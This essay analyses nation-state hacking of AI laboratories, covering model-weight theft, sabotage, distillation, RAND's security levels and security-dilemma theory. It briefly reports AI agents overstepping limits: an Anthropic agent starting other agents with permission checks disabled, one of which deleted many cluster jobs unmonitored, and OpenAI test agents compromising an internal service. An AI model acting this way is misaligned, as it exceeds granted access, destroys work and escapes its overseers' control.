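# Model theft, sabotage and the cybersecurity dilemma between rival AI powers

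## State hacking and what an AI laboratory has to lose

In state hacking, a government's operatives, or people working on its behalf, break into someone else's computer networks. Governments do it to learn secrets, to prepare for a future conflict and sometimes to cause damage. The companies that build the most capable AI models have become targets because a finished model, though expensive to make, is a set of files that a thief can copy. A state that breaks in to copy a model also gains much of the access it would need to damage the laboratory later, and the victim may be unable to tell which the intruder intended. Scholars of international relations would recognise this as a form of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safe make another feel less safe.

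Several states, including the United States, hack on a large scale. RAND (2024), an American research organisation's study of how to protect AI models, supplies much of the vocabulary used here and gives some rough figures. It cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, an FBI director's remark implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's spending on hacking.

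### What a laboratory holds

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called model weights. During training, which takes weeks or months, computers feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the final weights and knows the model's architecture (how the calculations that use the weights are arranged) can run the model.

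Because a training run may fail partway, engineers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one. A late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished weights. Checkpoints also let the owner recover from damage. A laboratory's compute is the chips and data centres it uses to train the model and later to serve it to customers.

RAND focused on the weights because they hold the results of all the work that went into making them. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A rival without the weights has to spend a similar amount, gather the data and rediscover the methods. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model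 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief can also run the copy without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing or slowing an attempt to copy them out of a network. The architecture is far smaller, and an engineer can memorise it. Customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so a company cannot keep the weights locked in a machine with no connections.

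### Secrecy, integrity and availability

An intruder can harm a laboratory in three quite different ways.

*Loss of a secret* occurs when someone copies the weights, the code or the research methods. The laboratory keeps everything it had, and its models still work as before. The secrets at stake now go beyond the models. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten the encryption that protects data worldwide, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. If an intruder found such discoveries in a laboratory's files, an intelligence service could use them immediately, without running a model.

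*Loss of integrity* occurs when someone alters the weights, the training data or the code. The model may then perform slightly worse, or misbehave only in particular circumstances. This can be hard to notice because everything keeps running.

*Loss of availability* means that training or service stops, for instance because someone has deleted checkpoints or disabled a data centre. The failure is usually obvious, but its cause may not be. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on a report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an accident at the company. An AI agent working for an employee started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. No monitoring covered the agents, so staff found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic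 believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If an owner cannot establish what its own software was trying to do, it will probably find a foreign intruder's purpose no easier to establish.

### The course of an intrusion

Most operations follow a similar sequence, which security specialists call a kill chain, though their details vary a good deal. The intruder chooses a target and studies its staff, suppliers and software, then gets in, perhaps through a software flaw, a stolen password, a supplier's product or an insider. Next, the intruder secures lasting access, often by leaving an implant, so that changing a password or restarting a machine does not end the operation. The first machine seldom holds what the intruder wants, so the intruder moves through the network, collecting permissions along the way, before taking the final action.

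RAND listed 38 routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights. They go beyond hacking to include bribery, extortion, armed break-in and placing a candidate in a job at the laboratory. RAND also notes that most of the advanced groups that conduct such operations stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

The final action is what separates the main kinds of operation:

- **Espionage** ends in exfiltration: the intruder copies data out.
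- **Pre-positioning** has no destructive final action yet. The intruder gains and holds access so as to be able to disrupt the system later.
- **Attack** ends in disruption, damage or corruption. An attack on a model, a training run or the compute behind it is sabotage.

These definitions are easy to apply once an operation is over, but they are much less help to a defender who finds an intruder halfway through, because theft and sabotage arguably share most of their earlier stages.

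### RAND's five security levels

How secure a laboratory's weights are depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources and capabilities. A security level (SL) is the protection a laboratory needs to withstand the corresponding class, and each class includes the abilities of those below it.

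| Level | Attackers whom the laboratory should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state services in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

An average technology company with only commonly available protections is at SL1. For rivalry between states, the important boundary is between SL3 and SL4. Of the 38 routes, the experts judged eight to be probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. To cross this boundary, a laboratory therefore needs new kinds of defences as well as more of those it already has. The experts agreed much less about what the strongest attackers can do than about the weaker ones,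 so the upper end of the scale is less certain.

RAND states that the study behind the scale covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and sets integrity and availability aside, although Faisal describes the scale as covering tampering as well as theft. Many of the same defences would presumably hinder a saboteur too, but a laboratory's level does not measure how well its training runs would survive an attack.

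### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The rating applies to the companies, not to particular models, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out. According to Faisal, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters said it could not verify the report. The one critic the newspaper named, Brianna Rosen, is a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said that neither is fully at level 3, and that level 3 is itself far below what is needed to defend against China's capabilities.

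Anthropic disputes how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the rating's precision, since an outsider may well miss defences that a company doesn't disclose. It does less to weaken the main point, which Anthropic has publicly conceded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are state attackers who combine several "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets the higher bar. The exact rating is uncertain, but it would be surprising if either laboratory had reached SL4.

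Part of the reason is that stronger security could slow research. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen lists three remedies, each of which could have this effect: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can access. Anthropic seems to accept SL4 as a goal for the industry as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations to other developers.

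The task is also getting harder. Anthropic expects attackers to gain from better models faster than defenders do, and its own compute is spreading across providers whose security varies. Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that a report that circulated inside the Trump White House argued that all the new American AI data centres are vulnerable to Chinese espionage.

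### Distillation and intrusion

Much of the public quarrel over Chinese copying of American models concerns distillation rather than hacking into laboratories. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model learns to imitate some of the stronger model's abilities, though the stronger model's weights never leave the laboratory.

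In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made the most detailed official accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that they had drawn billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe ways of posing as ordinary customers: resold access, proxy services that hide where a request comes from, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk for teams of developers to share. This may break a company's terms of use on an enormous scale, but it is done through the service the company sells, without breaking into its systems.

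RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, which makes sense for a study of every way to lose a model's capabilities. But distillation and breaking into a laboratory's network differ greatly in their risk of causing a crisis between states. A distiller who uses the same service as ordinary customers has no foothold in the network, and so no means of corrupting a training run or deleting a checkpoint. The agencies recommend something closer to tampering when they advise American companies to alter their answers subtly if they suspect distillation, so that the copier gets less out of them.

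Anthropic reasons that each measure against distillation, such as stricter checks on customers, makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. If that is right, preventing distillation could push some rivals towards intrusion, which is more dangerous.

### The public record

As of December 2026, no government or laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly, referring to models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is known to have been the work of a foreign intelligence service.

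The incidents that have come to light since then fall short of weight theft. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in one of its conference rooms, and the authorities later charged one of its engineers with planting it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, code or customer data, and that the criminal complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. Separately, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was accessible to them for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon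 filters off*. The contractors did not reach its weights.

Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, have also broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News reports in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). The episode is not direct evidence about states, but it gives some reason to question RAND's scale, which ranks attackers by their resources. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If so, small groups may soon attempt attacks that the scale assigns only to governments.

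AI laboratories behave as though states are already targeting them. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs monitoring its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to do so.

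The lack of a confirmed theft is probably not very reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a model would have strong reasons to keep quiet about it, and the laboratory might not know, because its own copy would still be there and working normally.

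## The security dilemma in computer networks

In a security dilemma, one state's precautions make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. Scholars developed the idea for armies, navies and nuclear weapons. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applied it to states that break into each other's computer networks. The theory fits AI laboratories less neatly, because a state that copies a model usually wants more than its own safety.

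### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

The scholar John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no higher authority stands over the groups concerned. Such groups fear that others will attack or dominate them, so they gather power. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. The cycle continues because nobody ever feels entirely safe. Herz thought that this cycle had operated through most of recorded history and that the nuclear stand-off was only its most extreme form.

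The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins, whereas a historian writing long afterwards often finds that each side was half right and that a predicament had set them against each other. Butterfield blamed what he called Hobbesian fear. It keeps each side from seeing the other's peaceful intentions, so even states anxious to avoid war come to believe in it, according to *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026). Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, but Herz thought adversaries could learn to understand each other, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008).

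Most later work builds on the American political scientist Robert Jervis, whose *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) defined the dilemma much as above and asked why it is worse at some times than at others. He contrasted states with private citizens, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do so could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies. The navy posed this danger even if British ministers sincerely had no wish to make others insecure.

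The dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty, just as only burglars need to fear a law against burglary. A government that reasons this way will see any objection to its arms as proof that the objector is hostile.

### Fear and greed

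Jervis used two games to separate the reasons states fail to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but the hunt fails if one leaves to chase a rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by exploiting a partner who cooperates. In both games, a state cooperates by showing restraint or defects by arming or attacking. The games differ only in how a state ranks the two best outcomes, mutual cooperation and exploiting the other's cooperation.

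| Outcome for a state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides show restraint | Best | Second |
| It exploits the other's restraint | Second | Best |
| Both sides defect | Third | Third |
| The other exploits its restraint | Worst | Worst |

A player in the Stag Hunt defects only out of fear that the other player will defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed is also a motive, and a player who expects to play only once should defect whatever the other does.

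Jervis thought that the danger of a rival exploiting a state's restraint does most to drive the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence, but one that a single surprise could ruin has to act on ambiguous signs. Leaders also act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. When American officials argued over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed the country was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. People now disagree in a similar way about how decisive a lead in AI would be.

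### Four worlds

Two further conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. In Jervis's sense, offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. He asked whether a dollar spent on attack takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset, and whether it is better, with the forces both sides already have, to strike first or to absorb the blow. The answer to the first question mostly affects arms races, while the answer to the second determines how dangerous a crisis is. An attacker who has one of these advantages often has the other too, but not always.

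The other condition is whether an observer can tell offence from defence. When observers can, peaceful states can recognise each other, they get some warning when a neighbour prepares to attack, and they can agree to ban the weapons that attackers need. Fortifications are fairly easy to classify, but most weapons are harder. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga complained that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at.

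Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | "Doubly dangerous" | A dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel secure |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | "Doubly stable" |

In the doubly dangerous world, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what they have. They therefore behave like aggressors, and crises tend to become wars. Jervis found no case that fitted perfectly, but Europe before 1914 came close because each side believed that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable lead. That belief was enough to create the danger, even though trenches and machine guns had in fact made defence far stronger than attack.

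Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, gives these conditions less weight, arguing that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If that is right, making laboratories easier to defend would do less to calm a rivalry over AI than Jervis's scheme implies. The scheme would still help identify what the victim of an intrusion would need to know to react calmly.

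### Insecure states and aggressors

In a security dilemma, neither side means harm. If one side is an aggressor, its rival faces an ordinary security problem instead. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024, in *Foreign Affairs*) explains why the difference matters for policy. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military strength and showing resolve, but the same measures may frighten a merely insecure state into the behaviour they were meant to prevent.

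Mistaking a state that seeks security for an aggressor does harm, and so does the reverse. Jervis notes that the British, thinking of how the First World War had begun, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a satisfied Germany, but Hitler's Germany was not satisfied. Glaser adds that analysts are wrong to assume that every country is either a greedy expansionist or a seeker of security.

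An attacker's motive matters less to the states it attacks. In 1799 the French government wanted only to protect the Republic and keep what it already held, but believed it could do so only by going on the offensive. Jervis points out that this defensive motive did not matter to the neighbours France attacked.

### Entering early

Buchanan argues that two nations that mean each other no harm, but don't trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. His case rests on four premises: states that want options later must intrude early, states that want only to defend themselves also gain from intruding, the victim has reason to fear any serious intrusion, and the usual remedies for a security dilemma work poorly. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a roundtable on his book, contains three reviews and a reply from Buchanan.

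Getting useful access to a network takes far more time and effort than the final act, as Hilary Hurd explains in a review for the Modern War Institute (2017). A state that might want to disrupt a network during a future crisis therefore has to break in beforehand. Buchanan adds that an intruder who has secured lasting access can leave it unused indefinitely.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of cybersecurity at Cornell, thinks this exaggerates how durable access is. Access is hard to keep in systems with no internet connection. Intruders are more likely to be discovered the longer they wait, and a change to the target's software can accidentally cut off their access.

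Her objection is sound, but it barely weakens the premise. If access doesn't last, a state that wants to keep it has to keep renewing it, which means more intrusions. The objection does change the intruder's incentives, since the intruder may feel some pressure to act before losing access.

### Entering to defend

The more original premise is that states that only want to defend themselves also have reason to intrude. A state inside a rival's networks can learn the rival's chosen targets and tools, and whether the rival has already broken in somewhere, and can then prepare countermeasures.

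Jervis had described a similar problem in the Cold War. A state worried about its missile submarines might study anti-submarine warfare only to learn what an enemy could do and how to guard against it. The enemy would see this research as preparation for sinking its own submarines.

The premise is true, but governments have alternatives to intruding. Hurd's Modern War Institute review stresses that Buchanan attributes many high-profile breaches to bad management. In 2015 intruders took the confidential data of millions of people from the US Office of Personnel Management, largely because the agency relied on outdated systems and lacked two-factor verification. A government with such problems could become much more secure by fixing them, without entering anyone else's network.

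The premise also fits some targets better than others. If American operatives broke into a Chinese hacking unit, they might learn which American laboratory it planned to enter next, a plainly defensive purpose. If they broke into a Chinese AI laboratory, they would mostly learn how good its models were. That information would be valuable to a worried government and might reassure it, but it would do little to prevent the next break-in at an American laboratory.

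### Why the victim fears the worst

Buchanan gives several reasons for a state to fear an intruder in an important network. The intruder can use the access to launch an attack or to reach other networks. What the intruder learns may affect a later conflict, and intrusions into intelligence agencies can expose the victim's operations. Slayton, who disagrees with much else in the book, accepts that offensive and defensive intrusions differ largely in the intruder's intention, and Hurd adds that intentions can change overnight.

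This differs somewhat from the problem Jervis described, which was whether an observer can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that the victim in Buchanan's account has to tell *collection* from *disruption*, or spying from sabotage. Lindsay notes that this difficulty is old, since a human agent can switch from one to the other, but he thinks it is particularly acute in computer networks.

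An intrusion can give a state reason to fear without giving it reason to retaliate, and Lindsay doubts that intrusions often escalate. Buchanan replies that victims sometimes misread them, as American officials did with the intrusions known as Moonlight Maze and Solar Sunrise in the late 1990s. But by Lindsay's account, Buchanan expects the most dangerous effects only when an intruder reaches the most vital systems during an unstable crisis. Whether an AI laboratory counts as vital depends on how much its government relies on it or expects from it.

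### The usual remedies and the balance of offence and defence

Buchanan considers four things that might ease a security dilemma and finds that each does little in computer networks. A defensive advantage would help, but officials believe offence has the advantage. Being able to tell offence from defence would also help, but the same intrusion can serve either. States can try to signal peaceful intentions through arms control, defensive doctrines or unilateral restraint, but they keep their hacking secret, so rivals have trouble checking those signals. Some scholars expect democracies to be more transparent and less warlike. Buchanan answers that a state's misplaced confidence in its own political system could make the dilemma worse. He proposes some remedies of his own, so the premise is best read as a claim that the standard ones are weak.

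Slayton disputes the claim that offence has the advantage. It is much easier to enter and stay inside a network connected to the internet than an isolated one in a hostile country, and well-managed organisations can defend themselves more cheaply than badly managed ones. She concludes that it makes sense to speak of a balance between offence and defence only for a particular pair of adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole. She also cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argues that if an attacking army depends more on its communications than a defending one, hacking that disrupts communications helps the defender. Strong offence in computer networks would then make conventional war less tempting.

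Slayton is suspicious of the sources of the belief that attackers have the advantage. Officials who promote it are often asking for more money and authority for their own offensive operations, and security companies profit from alarm. She does not accuse either group of lying, but thinks a sincere belief can still be wrong.

In his reply, Buchanan agrees that the balance varies from pair to pair and denies having claimed otherwise. He argues that scholars' views of the balance hardly matter, because policymakers act on their own perceptions. He finds that senior American military and intelligence leaders, President Obama and the writers of Chinese doctrine all believed that the attacker has the advantage. The generals of 1914 were also mistaken about the advantage of offence, and they went to war because of that belief.

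This reply saves the argument but weakens it. If the dilemma depends on what officials believe, it is less a permanent feature of computer networks than Buchanan suggests when he writes about the characteristics of the digital domain, and better evidence or defences could ease it. Slayton's approach is also more useful for AI, because it focuses on a particular intelligence service and a particular laboratory. If the security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 are roughly right, China's best services probably have the advantage in breaking into either company. Outsiders know much less about how well Chinese laboratories would resist American services.

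Even if attackers had a clear advantage in breaking in, that would answer only part of Jervis's question. A laboratory may be easy to break into but recover quickly from damage, in which case its rival would gain little by striking first. Poor security at the laboratories is therefore not enough to show that the rivals are in the doubly dangerous world.

### Partial knowledge and the lack of a status quo

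Buchanan adds two variables that he thinks earlier writers had left implicit. The first is how much states know about each other's capabilities, and how quickly they learn it relative to how quickly those capabilities appear. He considers partial knowledge the most dangerous condition, because a state that knows a rival is preparing something, but not how far the preparations have gone, has to guess how strongly to react. A state that knew nothing would have no reason to react, and one that knew everything could react in proportion.

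Governments can follow a rival's published AI models and may know that its intelligence services are interested in their own AI laboratories, but they can't be sure what those services have already copied or where they still have access.

Buchanan's other variable is an agreed status quo. An action looks threatening only by comparison with what is considered normal. States eventually reached a common understanding of what nuclear weapons and missile defences meant, but they have agreed on very little about hacking. There seems to be even less agreement about AI. If a government found a foreign intelligence service copying the weights of its leading model, it might call this ordinary espionage, the theft of a strategic weapon, or something in between, and the two sides might sincerely disagree about which it was.

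Both variables assume that the parties are states, which Nina Kollars, a scholar of military technology, regards as a weakness of the whole approach. Skilled hackers move in and out of government service, and the roundtable mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the army from nine to five and then for themselves. A victim may therefore be unsure what an intruder wants and how closely the intruder is tied to a state. Kollars thinks this uncertainty could restrain a victim reluctant to punish a government for a freelancer's work, though it also makes it easier for an aggressive government to deny responsibility. Buchanan is more sceptical about the power of individuals. He notes that only China could have turned its national internet filter into a weapon, as it did against the software site GitHub in 2015.

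### Whether theft for gain is a security dilemma

Slayton also objects to Buchanan's definition, in which states intrude to assure their own cybersecurity. She argues that they usually have wider aims. The United States and Israel entered the networks of Iran's nuclear facilities to keep Iran from getting a bomb and to provide an alternative to an Israeli air strike. Chinese industrial espionage is for economic and sometimes military gain. Stealing an AI model looks much like industrial espionage, since a thief who copies the weights avoids most of the cost of producing them.

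Jervis's two games can test whether a theft reflects a security dilemma. Here, cooperating means leaving the other side's laboratories alone, and defecting means breaking in. If a thief would stop once it was certain that its rival would never steal, it is playing the Stag Hunt and its motive is fear. If it would carry on anyway, it is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the best outcome is to exploit the other's restraint. Commercial theft fits the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so isn't strictly a security dilemma, because a free model is worth having however the victim behaves.

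Strategic theft is harder to classify. A government might steal a model because it fears that a rival with a large enough lead in AI could dominate it, much as fear drove the rush for the hydrogen bomb. But almost any theft can be described as defensive. Jervis quotes a French spokesman of 1930 who counted his country's economic interests and the world's respect for it as parts of its security, and warns that states that define security so broadly will almost surely clash. A stricter test is whether the thief would stop stealing if it had another way to be safe. Outsiders can seldom apply this test with confidence, and stolen weights are equally useful for profit and defence. Most thefts by states will probably have mixed motives, which is consistent with Glaser's warning against rigid categories.

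Buchanan's argument only partly applies to a thief who is mainly after gain. The thief still has to enter networks early, because the work is as slow as it is for any other intruder. But the premise that defenders have reason to intrude no longer applies, because this intruder isn't defending anything. Reassurance becomes less useful for preventing theft, since the thief isn't acting out of fear, while deterrence and better protection become more useful.

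A motive of gain may reduce the victim's fear a little, but most of the fear remains because it depends on what the intruder could do with the access. Jervis observes that foreign transport facilities alarm a state more when they have no commercial value, since only a military purpose can then explain them. By the same reasoning, an intruder in the controls of a waterworks, where there is little worth stealing, is more alarming than one in a laboratory full of valuable files. However, a saboteur in the laboratory can pass for a thief.

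A narrower dilemma remains over sabotage. Two states may each be eager to steal the other's models without intending to damage the other's training runs. Each finds the other's intruders in its laboratories and cannot rule out that they came to do damage. Each then prepares the means to sabotage the other's laboratories and data centres so that it could retaliate in kind, and the other side takes these preparations, when it discovers them, as confirmation of its fears. In Jervis's terms, the two states are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma over theft and the Stag Hunt over sabotage.

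This version requires only that access gained for theft would also be useful for sabotage, and that a competent defender could not readily tell which the intruder intended. If defenders could tell, the theft of a model would be an expensive loss and a serious grievance, but it would give the victim no particular reason to expect an attack.

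## Why access for theft resembles access for sabotage

Access gained for theft is useful for sabotage because the two operations need nearly the same things. A US National Academies study of cyberattack lists three requirements: a weakness in the target's systems, access to it, and a payload, which is whatever the intruder runs once inside. Only the payload differs, so the victim may mistake one operation for the other and act on that mistake.

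Writers tend to conflate the claim that an attacker must spy first with the claim that a spy is already able to attack. *Computer Network Exploitation vs. Computer Network Attack*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a 2011 European Union policy document that makes the first claim. It says that because an attack depends on earlier spying, what looks like espionage may be preparation for cyberwar. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) discusses the second claim as the proposition that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage, one of 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis had collected. The phrase echoes criminal law, in which a lesser included offence is one whose elements all belong to a more serious offence, as those of theft belong to robbery. On this view, access good enough for espionage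 includes everything an attacker needs.

Nearly every outsider who wants to attack an AI laboratory must spy on it first, since it is hard to do lasting damage to a training run without knowing how the laboratory manages it. Access gained by spying also allows sabotage in some parts of a laboratory, but not in others. An intruder who can read a file of weights cannot necessarily change it, and one who can change it may still be unable to tamper with the machines that are training the next model.

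### From the first approach to the final action

| Stage | What both need | What only one needs | What the defender may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the laboratory | Knowledge of its staff, suppliers and software | Thief: the location of the weights. Saboteur: the timing of training runs | Very little, since most of this happens elsewhere |
| Getting in | A way past the outer defences | Nothing | An odd login or an unfamiliar program |
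| Staying in | Access that survives a restart or a new password | Saboteur: access that lasts until the moment to act | An implant, or an account that nobody can explain |
| Moving through the network | Wider permissions and a picture of how systems connect | Thief: permission to read weights. Saboteur: permission to change or stop something | A familiar account active in unfamiliar places |
| Preparing | Some idea of what would raise an alarm | Thief: a route out for very large files. Saboteur: knowledge of how the laboratory would recover | Files gathering where they don't belong, or unusual interest in backups |
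| Final action | A payload | Thief: time to copy. Saboteur: a moment when damage would matter | A large outward transfer, a failure, or nothing at all |

Theft and sabotage are most alike while the intruder is getting in. Intruders use whatever opening they find, so the first machine they reach is a poor guide to their target. How long they stay is also a poor guide to their purpose. A saboteur stays to be able to do damage later, but a thief also has reason to stay, because the laboratory will probably have a better model to copy within months.

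The needs of a thief and a saboteur diverge as the intruder collects permissions, but even then a saboteur spends much of the time behaving like a spy. To do damage that the laboratory could not quickly repair, a saboteur has to learn how often the laboratory saves checkpoints, where it keeps spare copies and how soon its staff would notice a fault. This requires reading internal documents and perhaps copying them. A thief has less to learn and never needs to alter a training run. Signs that an intruder has read documents therefore fit either purpose, and signs of alteration ought to be treated as stronger evidence of sabotage.

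Thieves and saboteurs both look for checkpoints. A checkpoint from late in training is well worth stealing, and an attack on the training run would achieve little if the checkpoints survived, because training could resume from them. A defender who sees an intruder searching for checkpoints can therefore tell that the intruder is competent, but can tell little about whether they intend theft or sabotage.

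Theft and sabotage differ in how long the final action takes. A defender may catch a thief in the middle of copying, but a saboteur can delete files or stop a machine in moments. A defender who finds an intruder before either action may have interrupted a thief early or found a waiting saboteur, who might have acted with almost no warning.

### Signs that separate a thief from a saboteur

American intelligence officials regard stealing information as radically different from using hacked computers to cause harm, according to an article in the magazine Limn. They distinguish the two by intent, not by the number of computers involved. This is sensible, since a thief moving terabytes of data might pass through more machines than a saboteur who needed only one. But a defender cannot observe intent and has to infer it from what the intruder can do and has done.

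An intruder's permissions are the easiest evidence to check. An account that can read the weights but not alter them is enough to steal the model but not to corrupt it. Laboratories can make such accounts rare. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights, so a laboratory can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. An account that reads the whole file would then stand out.

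Finding that an intruder has permission only to read files is mildly reassuring, but intruders widen their access as they go, and one who can only read files today may be able to alter them next week. Permission to alter files is even weaker evidence of a plan to alter them. Intruders often take whichever account is available, and system administrators' accounts generally allow both reading and altering, so a thief who steals an administrator's password can gain the means of sabotage without having sought it.

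Bulk data leaving the network is stronger evidence of theft, because an intruder who only wanted sabotage would have no use for terabytes of weights. But the thief may also plan sabotage. A state that has copied a rival's best model may even have more reason to damage the original, since it would still have a copy. It might be more likely to do so if it stole the model out of fear of the rival's lead rather than for gain.

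A defender that finds no sign of a bulk data transfer still cannot rule out theft. The intruder may not have started copying, or may have been after the architecture or research methods, which are small enough to go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. The laboratory may also have missed the transfer. Logs, the automatic records of network activity, seldom cover everything, and an intruder with high enough privileges may be able to erase them.

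An intruder is more worrying in a system that holds nothing worth stealing. As Lohn points out, the most advanced models depend on large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. The controls for the power and cooling equipment contain no weights or research code, so theft would not easily explain an intrusion there. US officials reasoned similarly about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group whose purpose they judged largely from its choice of targets.

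Systems that seem to hold nothing worth stealing often contain useful intelligence. A foreign intelligence service might use power data to tell when a large training run starts and roughly how big it is. The scheduling system, which assigns computing jobs to chips, is even more useful because its list of jobs could reveal which experiments the laboratory considers most important. That makes it a plausible target for a spy, but a saboteur could also use it to stop work across the cluster. Access to cooling controls is stronger evidence of sabotage because they hold so little of use to anyone else. An intruder might also enter either system by accident, or on the way to another. Lohn notes that analysts still argue over whether foreign malware in critical infrastructure is there for spying or for a later attack.

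Changes to training data or code are the most direct evidence of sabotage. The computer security scholar Herbert Lin observes that spies usually make the smallest intervention that will get them the information. They don't want to disturb the system they are reading. A thief gains nothing by corrupting a model's training data, so a defender who finds that an outsider has done this has good reason to suspect sabotage.

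Whether altered code is evidence of sabotage depends on which code was altered. To stay hidden, a thief may change the software that controls logins or keeps records, which would help a saboteur just as much. A clumsy thief can also break things by accident. OpenAI reports that in early July 2026 AI agents in its test environment compromised an internal software service and caused an outage, though it attributes the models' behaviour to their attempts to solve the tests. If a foreign intruder had caused the same outage while looking for weights, the laboratory might have concluded that the outage was the aim.

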